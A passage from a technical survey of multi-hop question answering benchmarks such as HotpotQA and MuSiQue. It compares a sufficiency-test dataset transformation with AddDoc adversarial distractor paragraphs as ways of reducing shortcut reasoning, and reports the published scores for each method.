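The ordinary XLNet and the older recurrent baseline both scored lower on the transformed benchmark too, and the baseline lost more. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the larger loss to heavier reliance on disconnected reasoning. That doesn't fit well with their own probe, by which disconnected reasoning accounted for a larger share of XLNet's score than of the baseline's. The older network may simply have been worse at judging sufficiency. (They also ran controls to check that the new task and the grouped metric don't lower scores by themselves.)

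The same researchers used the sufficiency test again in *MuSiQue*, where it had a larger effect. A one-paragraph model scored 35.7 F1 on the answerable questions alone and 2.3 when it also had to recognise the unanswerable versions. Four models that could use several paragraphs scored between 41 and 52 on the first test and 14 to 17 points lower on the second. The one-paragraph model's score probably fell so far for at least two reasons. The model passed only one selected paragraph to the part that produced the answer, so it couldn't count supporting paragraphs as the HotpotQA version did. The distractors were also harder to dismiss, because the researchers took them from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection.

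*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on the same contrast. Each question comes with four contexts. The first has no real support for the answer, the second has part of it, the third has just enough, and the fourth adds redundant material. The main score is the share of questions that a model first answers with the third context. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on questions from HotpotQA and two other multi-hop benchmarks. A version trained only on sufficient contexts answered with every context and scored zero, although it had the best F1 on ordinary answerable questions. A version trained to switch from declining to answering at the third context scored 0.807. A baseline trained to output a rejection marker on insufficient contexts, with no special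 training on the switch, reached 0.781, so most of the improvement seems to come from including insufficient contexts in the training data.

### What a model can still exploit

Removing a supporting paragraph changes the context in ways unrelated to whether the remaining facts connect. For example, the context may share fewer words with the question. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such changes reveal a deletion on MuSiQue, with a classifier that used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question. The classifier scored the complete context higher than the same context with a supporting paragraph removed about 92% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is an easier test than the one on HotpotQA, where a model labels each context separately and must get all three right.

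Another way is to keep both paragraphs but break the link between them. On the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, Kasper's paragraph would still name Peter, but the paragraph about the 1992 vote would be about someone else. The words that match the question stay in place. With substitutions like this, the surface classifier's figure fell to 57%.

Substitution also leaves a trace that a language model can detect, because an unexpected name in an otherwise ordinary passage makes the text less probable. Han and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score the probability of each passage separately. In 99.7% of 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, the original passage scored higher than the edited one.

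To see whether trained models relied on the trace, they made a control version with the name changed in both passages, so that the link still held. They tested seven models that had learned to judge sufficiency from substituted MuSiQue contexts. On 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, these models ranked the original above the control version 82% to 97% of the time, even though the link held in both, so they had clearly learned to detect edits. They also ranked the control version above the version with the broken link 69% to 96% of the time, so they had learned something about the link too.

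In a further test, Han and colleagues used two replacement names so that each edited passage appeared once in an unbroken chain and once in a broken one, which means that adding up separate scores for the passages does not help. All 11 systems still favoured the unbroken chains, with win rates of 81% to 98%. But a program that only checked whether the linking name in one passage matched the title of the other got every pair right. Unlike disconnected reasoning, this program uses one passage to judge the other, but it does so without understanding either. Han and colleagues conclude that their measurements show sensitivity to matching names but do not establish multi-hop reasoning.

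### What the method requires

Like the original probe, the transformation needs annotated supporting facts and a context whose paragraphs can appear in any order. Trivedi and colleagues used only HotpotQA's paragraph annotations because they found the sentence annotations too noisy. *FactCG* (2025) extends the contrast between sufficient and insufficient evidence beyond question answering to fact-checking models, using documents annotated with sets of sentences that are just enough to judge a claim.

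The context must not contain duplicate evidence. One HotpotQA question asks which genre both Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie sing. The annotated supporting facts are the paragraphs about the two singers, but a distractor paragraph about a song also describes Diffie as a country music artist. If the transformation removes Diffie's own paragraph, the context is still sufficient and the label "insufficient" is wrong. A model that correctly connects the remaining facts would lose all its points on the question.

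Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check one random distractor for each of 115 questions, and in 2 cases it could replace a supporting paragraph. That sounds negligible, but each question has eight distractors. If the rate of 1.7% holds for all of them independently, about 13% of questions have at least one replacement. (With only two cases, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.)

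*MuSiQue* deals with duplicates more thoroughly. It builds each question from simpler ones with known answers. To make a context insufficient, it picks one of the simpler questions and leaves out every paragraph that contains that question's answer, even those not annotated as supporting. One of the researchers judged 50 of the resulting items by hand and agreed with the label on 45.

Outside knowledge is less of a problem for the transformation than for the original probe. A model that has already learned that Peter Schmeichel is Kasper's father can still earn full credit if it detects that the context doesn't include this fact. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a model that connects facts has an advantage because it can check whether the context supports each link. But the model has to base its judgement on the context alone. If it labels the context "sufficient" because it learned the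 missing fact elsewhere, it scores zero, even if it connected the facts properly and answered correctly.

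## How do adversarial examples block a shortcut, and what does training on them change?

Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 bridge questions from HotpotQA and found that word matching was enough to answer 26 of them. To block this shortcut, their AddDoc procedure adds paragraphs that match the same words but contain a false answer. The correct answer stays the same, so AddDoc needs no new label or scoring rule.

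### How AddDoc makes a false paragraph

One HotpotQA question asks, in effect, where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. The paragraph on Warrier mentions that he worked at Tata Consultancy Services, and the paragraph on Tata gives its headquarters as Mumbai. None of the distractor paragraphs mentions a headquarters, so a model can look for that word and answer "Mumbai" without identifying Warrier's employer.

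AddDoc changes the context as follows.

1. Copy the supporting paragraph that contains the answer, here the one on Tata.
2. Replace the answer in the copy with a similar one. AddDoc looks among the ten nearest neighbours of "Mumbai" in GloVe, a set of word vectors that places words with similar uses close together, and picks "Delhi".
3. Replace the title wherever it appears in the copy. Warrier did work for Tata, so if the copy kept that name, "Delhi" would become a second correct answer. AddDoc picks a random title from the dataset, here "Valencia Street Circuit".
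4. If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting paragraph, replace that too.
5. Put the copy in place of a distractor, so that the context still has ten paragraphs.

The copy describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company headquartered in "Delhi, Maharashtra". A search for "headquartered" finds two cities, and only the paragraph on Warrier shows which one is right. The baseline model answered "Mumbai" on the original item but then switched to "Delhi".

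If none of the neighbouring words is suitable, AddDoc uses the answer to another question. In a longer answer, it changes only one word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" became "World's Best Defender". It skips comparison questions, which make up 21% of the development set, because Jiang and Bansal judged that a single Wikipedia article rarely answers one.

The method assumes that a title links the two supporting paragraphs. If something else also links them, the false answer could be correct too. Jiang and Bansal read 50 of the changed items and found no such case, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

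### Keeping the false paragraphs from giving themselves away

The random titles could create a new shortcut. Tata Consultancy Services appears in Warrier's paragraph as well as its own, but no other paragraph in the context mentions Valencia Street Circuit. A model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else. For each false paragraph, AddDoc therefore adds a real one that contains the same title, again in place of a distractor. (Valencia Street Circuit is a motor-racing track, so the companion might be about a race held there.)

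Jiang and Bansal also trained models on contexts without this title-balancing step and tested them on contexts with it. The models did just as well, so they had apparently not learned to use the titles. The researchers kept the step in case later models learned to use them.

A model can also learn a shortcut from the position of false text. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, added a false sentence to some of the training texts in SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about single paragraphs. When the false sentence always came last in training, the model scored 79.5 F1 on test items that also had it last but only 52.0 on items that had it first, because it had learned to discount the last sentence. A model trained with false sentences at random positions scored 76.3 and 77.4 on the same two tests. Jiang and Bansal therefore inserted their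 false paragraphs at random positions in the training data.

Title balancing does not remove other clues. A strong model might detect AddDoc's copies by their improbable names, as in the substitution tests by Han and colleagues. For example, Delhi is not in Maharashtra, and few software companies are named after a racing circuit.

### Four models, with and without adversarial training

For training, Jiang and Bansal used contexts with four false paragraphs for each supporting paragraph that contains the answer. Four false paragraphs and a companion for each would fill all eight distractor places. They added a random 40% of the adversarial examples to the full ordinary training set. If each training question had one adversarial version, about 29% of the combined set was adversarial.

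They tested a one-hop baseline, which compares the question with the context in a single pass, and a two-hop model, which makes two passes. The two-hop model has a control unit that selects which words of the question to focus on in each pass. On the Schmeichel question, the unit is meant to focus on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" first and the 1992 vote second. They trained each model with and without supporting-fact supervision, which also trains the model to mark the sentences that support the answer.

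The table gives EM on the original development set and on a version with four false paragraphs. All the results are from 2019.

| Model | Ordinary training, original test | Ordinary training, adversarial test | Adversarial training, original test | Adversarial training, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-hop with supporting-fact supervision | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
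| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop with supporting-fact supervision | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The false paragraphs lowered the baseline's score by 15.65 points. AddDoc leaves about a fifth of the questions unchanged, so the average loss on the others must have been about 20 points. Adversarial training recovered 10.98 of the 15.65 points, or 70%. The gap between the two test sets shrank by 75%, from 15.65 to 3.90 points, partly because the score on the original test fell slightly.

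Of the other models, the two-hop model without supporting-fact supervision recovered only 46% of its loss and dropped 2 points on the original test. Both models with the supervision ended up with almost no gap (0.47 and 0.21 points), and their scores on the original test rose.

### Supporting facts and model design

Adversarial training was the most effective single change to the baseline, but not by a wide margin. It raised the score on the adversarial test by 11.0 points. With ordinary training data, switching to the two-hop model raised the score by 8.0 points, and adding supporting-fact supervision raised it by 7.3. Combining these two changes raised it by only 5.6 points, less than either did alone.

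Adversarial training and supporting-fact supervision combined well. Together they raised the one-hop model's score from 26.67 to 44.65, a gain of 18.0, which is close to the 18.3 sum of their separate gains. A likely reason is that the supporting-fact labels mark which of several nearly identical paragraphs is evidence. A model trained only on answers has to learn without those labels why "Mumbai" is right and "Delhi" is wrong. The survey by Mavi and colleagues cites another group's finding that this kind of supervision helps on adversarial examples.

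Extra labels also explain part of the two-hop model's results. Jiang and Bansal trained it to identify both the answer and the link between the paragraphs, such as Tata Consultancy Services. Without the link labels, it scored 31.80 on the adversarial test after ordinary training, still 5 points above the baseline. After adversarial training, it scored 37.37, slightly below the baseline's 37.65. So the two-pass design alone made no visible difference once the training data contained false paragraphs. The control unit mattered less than the link labels, since removing it lowered the score by 2.3 points after ordinary training and 0.4 after adversarial training.

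*Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2019) describes a more elaborate network that did better. It splits a question into parts and assigns each to a specialised module, again with training on the link. After ordinary training it scored 44.70 on the adversarial test, about the same as the one-hop model with both supervision and adversarial training. Adversarial training raised its score to 49.25, within 0.1 points of its score on the original test.

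### Does a higher adversarial score mean that a model joins facts?

Jiang and Bansal checked whether the gain depended on details of the training examples. When they put the four false paragraphs at the beginning of the context instead of at random positions, no adversarially trained model's score moved by more than about 0.3 points. Eight false paragraphs were harder than four. The one-hop and two-hop models each lost about 3.5 points, while the versions with supporting-fact supervision lost 1.2 and 2.6. (Eight false paragraphs and eight companions can't all fit into eight distractor places, so the harder test may differ in more than the number of false answers.)

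So the models had not simply memorised where the false paragraphs were or how many to expect, although AddDoc still produced all of those paragraphs.

Adversarial training made errors rarer, but those that remained were much the same as before. Jiang and Bansal looked at questions that a one-hop model answered correctly on the original test but incorrectly with false paragraphs present. After ordinary training, 96.3% of these wrong answers included text from a false paragraph, and after adversarial training 95.4% did. High percentages were to be expected, though, because they chose only questions that the model got right until the context changed. The model also predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so some answers ran across several paragraphs and could include a false one by accident.

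A related 2019 experiment by Min and colleagues is a useful control. Their one-paragraph BERT model can't join facts from two paragraphs, so any improvement it makes must come from something else. They used Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors instead of writing false ones. For each question, they retrieved 50 with the same kind of search that HotpotQA uses and chose the eight that the model rated most likely to contain an answer. With these distractors, the model's score fell from 67.1 F1 to 46.8. When they chose new distractors for the training set in the same way and retrained the model, its score recovered to 60.1.

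That is about 66% of the loss, close to the 70% that AddDoc training recovered for the one-hop baseline. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the distractors, models and scores all differ. Still, a model that can't join facts recovered most of what it had lost, so recovery after adversarial training is weak evidence of joining. AddDoc does set a harder test in one respect, because it guarantees a rival answer to the words the shortcut relies on, whereas a real Wikipedia paragraph may just look relevant. Trivedi and colleagues later examined the question more directly by applying their DiRe probe to AddDoc's data.

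### Questions that false paragraphs can't repair

AddDoc can't fix the question about the producers of Jennifer Kent's first film, because the paragraph on *The Babadook* answers it completely. The model gave the same correct answer with and without a false paragraph. A copy changed to describe another director's first film wouldn't contradict the true paragraph, but it would no longer match the question, so a model that looks for Kent's name could ignore it.

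Redundant questions have a similar problem. One question asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and describes him as an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has only one founder, so a reader can answer without the description. A false paragraph about a different company wouldn't block this shortcut, because the question names Kaiser Ventures.

These two kinds made up 34 of the 100 bridge questions that Min and colleagues sorted. Even if the false paragraphs were perfect, a model could therefore still answer about a third of the bridge questions in the adversarial test correctly using only one paragraph.

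Jiang and Bansal suggest writing future questions with a less specific last part. They contrast the Schmeichel question, which ends with the organisation and year of the vote, with one that asks what government position was held by "the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer" in a certain film. "Government position" gives a model fewer words to match. But Min and colleagues use the same question as an example of weak distractors, since only one actress in its ten paragraphs held a government position. A vaguer question therefore helps only if the context also contains another plausible answer.

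### Distractors in the training of current models

AddDoc's false paragraphs are not linked to the starting point of the reasoning chain. For example, nothing connects Warrier to Valencia Street Circuit, so following links from Warrier would never lead a model there. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) make this criticism in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* and report that AddDoc did not lower the scores of the three large language models they tested. Their own false paragraphs come in pairs that form a complete but wrong chain. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) go further and write one false chain for each step at which a model could go wrong.

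Researchers now use such chains in training as well. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes training data built partly from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A large language model writes passages that follow part of the correct chain and then lead to a wrong conclusion. The procedure discards passages that contain the correct answer or make the question ambiguous. It also removes questions that can be answered from a single piece of evidence, the kind that AddDoc could not repair. *LongTraceRL* (2026) takes its distractors from the behaviour of AI search agents.

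How a model learns from distractors matters at least as much as the distractors themselves. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant or misleading text to 11 tests and compared ways of training three open reasoning models to cope with it. The table shows averages for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, when the added text was written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

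| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the correct answer | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the correct answer and for finding the right evidence | 33.4 |

Fine-tuning on examples lowered the average score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor type. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, meaning that the new training damaged existing abilities. Adding the reward for finding evidence, which resembles supporting-fact supervision, raised the average in all nine combinations, but not the score on every test. On MuSiQue, with the same misleading text, Qwen3-4B scored 22.4 when rewarded only for correct answers and 20.5 with both rewards.

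*The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports much better results from fine-tuning models that answer directly instead of reasoning at length. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. Half the questions had one relevant passage and four highly misleading ones, and the other half had only misleading ones. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark that was not in the training data, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.0%. Training on ordinary search results raised it to between 78.7% and 79.4%.

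Most of that improvement was on questions whose answer was in none of the passages, where accuracy rose from 39.8% to 68.9%. When a relevant passage was present, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 87.0%, and training on ordinary search results did as well or slightly better. The model had mainly become better at using its own knowledge when the passages didn't help. AddDoc's contexts always contain the correct answer, so it tests instead whether the model can tell that answer apart from the false ones.

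## Which method reduces the measured effect more, and do the two add up?

In the closest direct comparison, dataset transformation lowered the measured effect of disconnected reasoning more than adversarial paragraphs did, and using both lowered it slightly further. *Measuring and Reducing Non-Multifact Reasoning in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the paper on the DiRe condition, described the two methods as complementary. The later version reports an experiment on HotpotQA that tests this.

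Trivedi and colleagues applied their transformation to the original HotpotQA and to Jiang and Bansal's version, which includes AddDoc's false paragraphs. They then used XLNet to compute a dataset-level DiRe score for each of the four datasets, two with the transformation and two without. Computing this score involves training on the probe as well as testing on it, so the false paragraphs were in both the training and test data.

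The scores below are joint F1, and lower is better. Joint F1 multiplies the F1 scores for the answer and the supporting sentences on each question, so a model with 0.8 for the answer and 0.5 for the sentences gets 0.4.

| | Not transformed | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Without false paragraphs | about 48 to 60 | 36 |
| With false paragraphs | 47 | 33 |

Trivedi and colleagues do not state the joint score for the original HotpotQA in their text, but it can be estimated from their other results. It must have been at least 48, because the transformation lowered every measure by between 12 and 26 points. It can't have been above about 60, because a joint score is never higher than the score for answers alone, which was 59.8.

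The transformation alone therefore removed 12 to 24 points, and the false paragraphs alone removed 1 to 13. The transformation removed 11 points more, wherever the original score lies in its range.

### Do the effects add up?

How much each method lowers the score depends on which one comes first. Adding false paragraphs to the transformed dataset lowers the score by 3 points, from 36 to 33. Transforming the dataset that already has false paragraphs lowers it by 14 points, from 47 to 33.

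The effects of two methods are additive if using both removes as many points as the sum of what each removes alone. The effects overlap if using both removes fewer points than that sum, for example because both methods block the shortcut on the same questions. They reinforce each other if using both removes more. "Complementary" is a weaker term, meaning only that each method removes something the other leaves, which can be true in all three cases.

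The scores fit the weaker term, since 33 is lower than both 36 and 47. The false paragraphs removed 3 points from the transformed dataset, so the effects are additive only if they also removed 3 from the original, which would put the original score at 50. The effects overlap if the original score was higher than 50 and reinforce each other if it was lower. The possible range for the original score includes all three cases. At 60, the separate effects would be 13 and 24, a total of 37, but the two methods together would remove only 27. At 48, the separate effects would be 1 and 12, a total of 13, but together they would remove 15.

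Han and colleagues had a similar problem in *ChainCheck*. They wanted to compare broken and unbroken chains, each with and without edited text, but a broken chain can't be made without an edit. With only three of the four combinations, they could not estimate how the two factors interact.

Whether the two effects add up also depends on whether they are measured in points or as shares. Suppose that each method independently blocks a fixed share of the questions still open to the shortcut. The second method then has fewer questions left to block, so it removes fewer points even though it works just as well. By this standard, the two methods would be independent if the original score were about 51 (47 × 36 / 33).

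### Two different scoring rules

The 11-point gap is hard to interpret because the 47 and the 36 come from different scoring rules. On the dataset with false paragraphs, XLNet only had to find the answer and the supporting sentences. On the transformed dataset, it also had to get all three labels right to earn any credit. The same answers would therefore score no higher under the second rule.

The comparison is defensible because the stricter rule is part of the transformation. But a model could also get labels wrong just because the labelling task is hard, and the scores do not separate these two causes.

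Trivedi and colleagues ran a control that partly addresses this. They made three copies of each question, removed one random distractor from each copy, and gave credit only if the model found the answer and the supporting facts on all three. XLNet's EM scores barely fell, so grouping items lowers scores only slightly when every item in a group involves the same task. But the control used ordinary contexts with both supporting facts and had no sufficiency labels, so we can't tell from it how much of the 11-point gap comes from the labelling task.

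The drop from 36 to 33 is cleaner evidence because both scores use the stricter rule and only the false paragraphs differ. It supports the narrow conclusion that false paragraphs make a transformed dataset slightly harder to solve by disconnected reasoning.

A lower DiRe score can also mean that the benchmark has become harder for every kind of reasoning. The first version of the paper shows this by reporting the shortcut's effect as a share of the model's ordinary score. Those figures use exact match (EM) and come from an earlier form of the probe.

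| XLNet, EM | Ordinary score, original | Ordinary score, transformed | Share open to disconnected reasoning, original | Share open to disconnected reasoning, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 57.7 | 46.7 | 81.6% | 70.7% |
| Answer and supporting paragraphs | 55.1 | 46.5 | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| Answer and supporting sentences | 31.3 | 28.8 | 72.5% | 67.4% |

In the last row, multiplying each score by its share gives 22.7 points for disconnected reasoning on the original dataset and 19.4 on the transformed one, a fall of about 15%. The ordinary score also fell, so the share dropped by only 5 percentage points. Disconnected reasoning could still account for most of XLNet's score on the transformed benchmark.

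### How far the result generalises

The comparison covers one model and one dataset. Training XLNet took about two days per run, and Trivedi and colleagues report no repeated runs for it. HotpotQA's development set has more than 7,000 questions, so the choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain a 3-point difference. Random variation between training runs might explain some of it, but this variation matters less for the 11-point and 14-point differences.

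The EM scores follow the same pattern. False paragraphs had a minor effect, and the transformation had a large one on both the original dataset and the one with false paragraphs. The drops were smaller than with F1 because EM gives no partial credit and the scores start lower. Since the ranking is the same under EM, partial credit can't explain it, but the EM scores come from the same experiment as the F1 scores. If the false paragraphs also had a minor effect on F1, the original joint score was near the bottom of its range, where the two effects are close to additive.

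Later tests of other models don't settle the ranking either. Bhuiya and colleagues ran a version of the probe on Llama-2-13b, a language model from 2023, by removing the paragraph that links the question to the answer. With a few examples in its prompt, the model scored 44.2 F1 on 5,000 items. So a model that had not been fine-tuned on the probe could also use the shortcut, but this experiment did not include the transformation.

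The comparison is also between datasets, so it doesn't show that a model trained on the transformed data would rely on shortcuts less than one trained with false paragraphs. Showing this would require training one model on each dataset and running the same probe on both.

### Why the two methods could combine

False paragraphs and missing facts interfere with different parts of a shortcut. Word matching works only if a single paragraph matches the question, and a false paragraph provides a second match. Disconnected reasoning doesn't involve checking whether the other supporting fact is present, so it doesn't work on the sufficiency test, where the model must recognize when a fact is missing.

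The Schmeichel question shows how one method can remove a shortcut that the other misses. Suppose a model checks separately for a paragraph about Kasper Schmeichel and for one that mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992. It labels the context "sufficient" if it finds both, without checking that the second paragraph is about Kasper's father.

| Context | Correct label | Model's label, transformation only | Model's label, transformation and false paragraph |
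|---|---|---|---|
| Kasper's paragraph missing | insufficient | insufficient | insufficient |
| Peter's paragraph missing | insufficient | insufficient | sufficient |
| Complete | sufficient | sufficient | sufficient |

With the transformation alone, this model gets every label right. With a false paragraph alone, it has two candidate answers but may still guess the right one. With both methods, when Peter's paragraph is missing, the false paragraph about R. Kelly Schmeichel takes its place, so the model finds a 1992 vote, labels the context "sufficient" and scores zero for the question.

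If this happened often, the false paragraphs should have removed more than 3 points from the transformed dataset. One reason they didn't is that AddDoc skips comparison questions and can't repair about a third of the bridge questions, which together make up nearly half of the development set.

Another likely reason is that XLNet trained on contexts with false paragraphs in them, so it could learn to recognise and ignore them.

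This also helps interpret the gains from adversarial training. In the probe version of the question about Sachin Warrier's employer, the context that gives Mumbai as a headquarters lacks the paragraph on Warrier. If it also includes the false paragraph giving Delhi, nothing in the text favours either city. XLNet still reached 47 on the whole dataset. Some of that score must come from questions that AddDoc doesn't change or can't repair, and some may come from lucky guesses or clues in the false paragraphs. None of it can come from connecting the two supporting facts, because XLNet's input never contained both. A model can therefore do fairly well on AddDoc's data without learning to join facts.

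### Blocking two shortcuts during training

Guo and colleagues report all four scores for a related comparison, in which training blocks two shortcuts separately and together. Their 2022 method changes how the model learns from the benchmark without changing the benchmark itself.

The first shortcut is to judge a paragraph without considering the rest of the context. The second is to choose a paragraph by eliminating the others. If a question asks "until when" someone served and none of the other paragraphs has a range of dates, a model can choose the remaining paragraph regardless of what it contains.

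For each paragraph, the model makes three predictions during training:

1. One uses the real paragraph and the real context.
2. One uses the real paragraph but replaces the others with paragraphs from unrelated questions, so that only the first shortcut can work.
3. One keeps the other paragraphs but corrupts some of the words in this one, so that only elimination can work.

During training, the model adds the three predictions, subtracts a learned constant, and fits the result to the correct label. The second and third predictions can account for whatever the shortcuts explain, leaving the first to learn the rest. At test time, the model uses only the first prediction, minus the same constant.

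The table gives F1 scores for BERT on HotpotQA. In the first three columns of scores, which are for the probe, lower is better.

| Shortcut blocked in training | Probe, answer | Probe, supporting sentences | Probe, joint | Original test set, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.5 | 64.1 | 32.5 | 64.2 |
| Judging a paragraph alone | 50.2 | 61.9 | 32.8 | 65.7 |
| Elimination | 48.8 | 57.7 | 30.1 | 66.0 |
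| Both | 45.5 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 63.9 |

On the joint measure, blocking the first shortcut raised the probe score by 0.3 points and blocking the second lowered it by 2.4. If the effects were additive, blocking both would have lowered the score by 2.1 points, but it lowered it by 5.8, so the two reinforced each other. On answers, blocking either shortcut alone made the probe score worse, and only blocking both improved it. Guo and colleagues say this is because a model with one shortcut blocked can use the other.

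This is the best reason to expect that combining remedies could do more than the HotpotQA comparison suggests. But the detailed breakdown is for BERT only, and the full method worked less well on some other models. It lowered XLNet's joint probe score only from 34.6 to 33.6, and raised DFGN's from 30.4 to 31.7. The two training changes also differ from the sufficiency test and AddDoc, since corrupting a few words, for instance, does not create a believable false answer.

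### A benchmark built with several remedies

*MuSiQue*, a later benchmark from the researchers who designed the transformation, included several remedies from the start. One of its questions asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia. It combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

1. Collect single-step questions from five existing datasets, and pair them up where the answer to one appears in the other.
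2. Discard pairs that don't require both steps. A model first tries to answer the opening question without any text. Another model then tries the second question with the linking name hidden ("Who succeeded ___?"), given the right paragraph and nine distractors. If either model does too well, the pair goes.
3. Join the remaining pairs into questions with two to four steps.
4. Divide the questions so that the training data has no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph in common with the development and test data.
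5. Give each question 20 paragraphs, with distractors taken from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection.
6. Have crowd workers check the links and write each combined question in natural language.
7. Make an unanswerable version of each question by removing the paragraphs that contain the answer to one of its steps.

The filter in step 2 passed 74.5% of the opening questions but only 26.5% of the second ones. The researchers then trained the filtering models on the finished dataset and applied the filter again to the development questions. This time 79.0% of the second questions passed, so about a fifth had become answerable with the name hidden. A filter removes the shortcuts its models can exploit at the time, but models trained on the filtered data can find more.

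The finished benchmark has 24,814 answerable questions. Its dataset-level DiRe score for answers is 37.8 F1, against 68.8 for HotpotQA, with the same model design and 20,000 training examples each. This 31-point difference does not include any effect of the sufficiency test, because the researchers measured the scores on answerable questions only.

Part of the difference arises because MuSiQue is harder overall. With both supporting facts available, the same model design scored 47.3 on MuSiQue, so its DiRe score of 37.8 is 80% of its ordinary score. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which did not go through this filter, the DiRe score of 63.4 is also 80% of the ordinary score of 79.5. By this rough comparison, disconnected reasoning accounts for about the same share of the ordinary score on both datasets, though it yields far fewer points on MuSiQue.

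### What each construction step contributes

The researchers also built versions of MuSiQue with individual steps changed. The table gives answer F1 for a model that answers from one selected paragraph and for one that reads the whole context. The last column gives the difference, a rough guide to how much a model gains by using more than one paragraph.

| Version | One paragraph | Whole context | Difference |
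|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| No filter | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| Random split into training and test data | 85.1 | 87.3 | 2.2 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 paragraphs instead of 20 | 28.0 | 54.1 | 26.1 |
| 10 paragraphs, distractors from all of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 57.2 | 14.7 |

The careful split had the largest effect. With a random split, even a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question scored 69.5, compared with 3.4 under the full design. MuSiQue reuses single-step questions in many combinations, so a random split puts the same facts in the training and test data, and a model can memorise them. Although the careful split is neither a sufficiency test nor an adversarial paragraph, the other steps did little to lower the one-paragraph model's score without it.

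Some overlap remains even with the careful split. Han and colleagues found that only 58.9% of the development questions have no supporting documents that also appear in the training data. The split kept paragraphs apart, but two paragraphs can come from the same Wikipedia article.

The filter and the split reinforce each other, and simple arithmetic is enough to show it. Removing the filter raised the one-paragraph score by 27.2 points, and removing the split raised it by 53.1. If the effects were additive, a version with neither would score 112, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. So the two steps together must remove at least 12 points more than the sum of what each would remove alone. This fits the explanation that Guo and colleagues give for their own results. Filtering out disconnected questions helps little if a model can memorise the answers, and preventing memorisation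 helps less if the questions can be answered without connecting the facts. (The version without the filter used machine-written questions, which may have affected its score.)

The combined effect of harder distractors and more paragraphs depended on the model. Compared with 10 paragraphs from all of Wikipedia, harder distractors alone lowered the one-paragraph model's score by 14.5 points, and using 20 paragraphs alone lowered it by 0.8. Both together lowered it by 10.5, less than harder distractors did alone. For the model that reads the whole context, harder distractors alone lowered the score by 3.1 points, and using 20 paragraphs alone lowered it by 6.9. Both together lowered it by 14.9, more than the sum of the separate effects.

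With hard distractors, going from 10 to 20 paragraphs lowered the whole-context model's score by 12 points but raised the one-paragraph model's score by 4. These results support *MuSiQue*'s claim that a longer context makes the benchmark harder, but not that it reduces shortcuts. The gap between the two models was largest with 10 hard paragraphs, so by that measure this version best rewarded using more than one paragraph.

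### Adding the unanswerable questions

In *MuSiQue*, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 F1 to 2.3 when it also had to recognise the unanswerable versions. The stricter scoring alone doesn't explain a fall of this size, because a model that guessed each of the two labels in a pair at random would get both right a quarter of the time and keep about 9 of the 35.7 points. The one-paragraph model did worse, probably because it often gave both versions the same label. The best model that could use several paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8, but still scored well above the 13 points it would have kept by guessing the labels at random.

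The one-paragraph model lost much less on HotpotQA. MuSiQue's harder distractors may be part of the reason, but it also has longer questions, filtered pairs and a stricter split. The researchers did not test unanswerable pairs with easy distractors or without the filter, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall to 2.3 depends on those other steps. The table of construction steps has the same limit. Most of its rows change one part of the finished benchmark, so they measure only what that part adds to the others, such as the step from 36 to 33 for AddDoc. Only the distractor experiment includes all four combinations of its two factors, and both factors concern the context rather than the sufficiency test.

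## How is each method checked against the original test set?

Adding adversarial examples to the training data leaves the original test set unchanged. Researchers can therefore test a model on the same items, with the same scoring rule, after ordinary training and again after adversarial training. Jiang and Bansal did this and found that AddDoc training lowered their baseline model's EM by 0.8 points.

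Dataset transformation replaces the items and the scoring rule, so the old and new scores measure different things. A lower score may mean that the shortcut no longer works, but it may also mean that the added task is hard for unrelated reasons or that some of the new labels are wrong. Researchers need other evidence to rule out the last two explanations.

### Inoculation

When a model does much worse on a changed version of a benchmark, it may lack an ability that the new items require, or it may never have seen items like them. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell these cases apart in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train a model on the original data and measure the gap between its scores on the original and changed test sets. They then fine-tune it on a small number of changed examples, at most 1,000, and test it on both sets again. There are three main outcomes.

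| After inoculation | Likely explanation | Tests with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and the original score holds | The original training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
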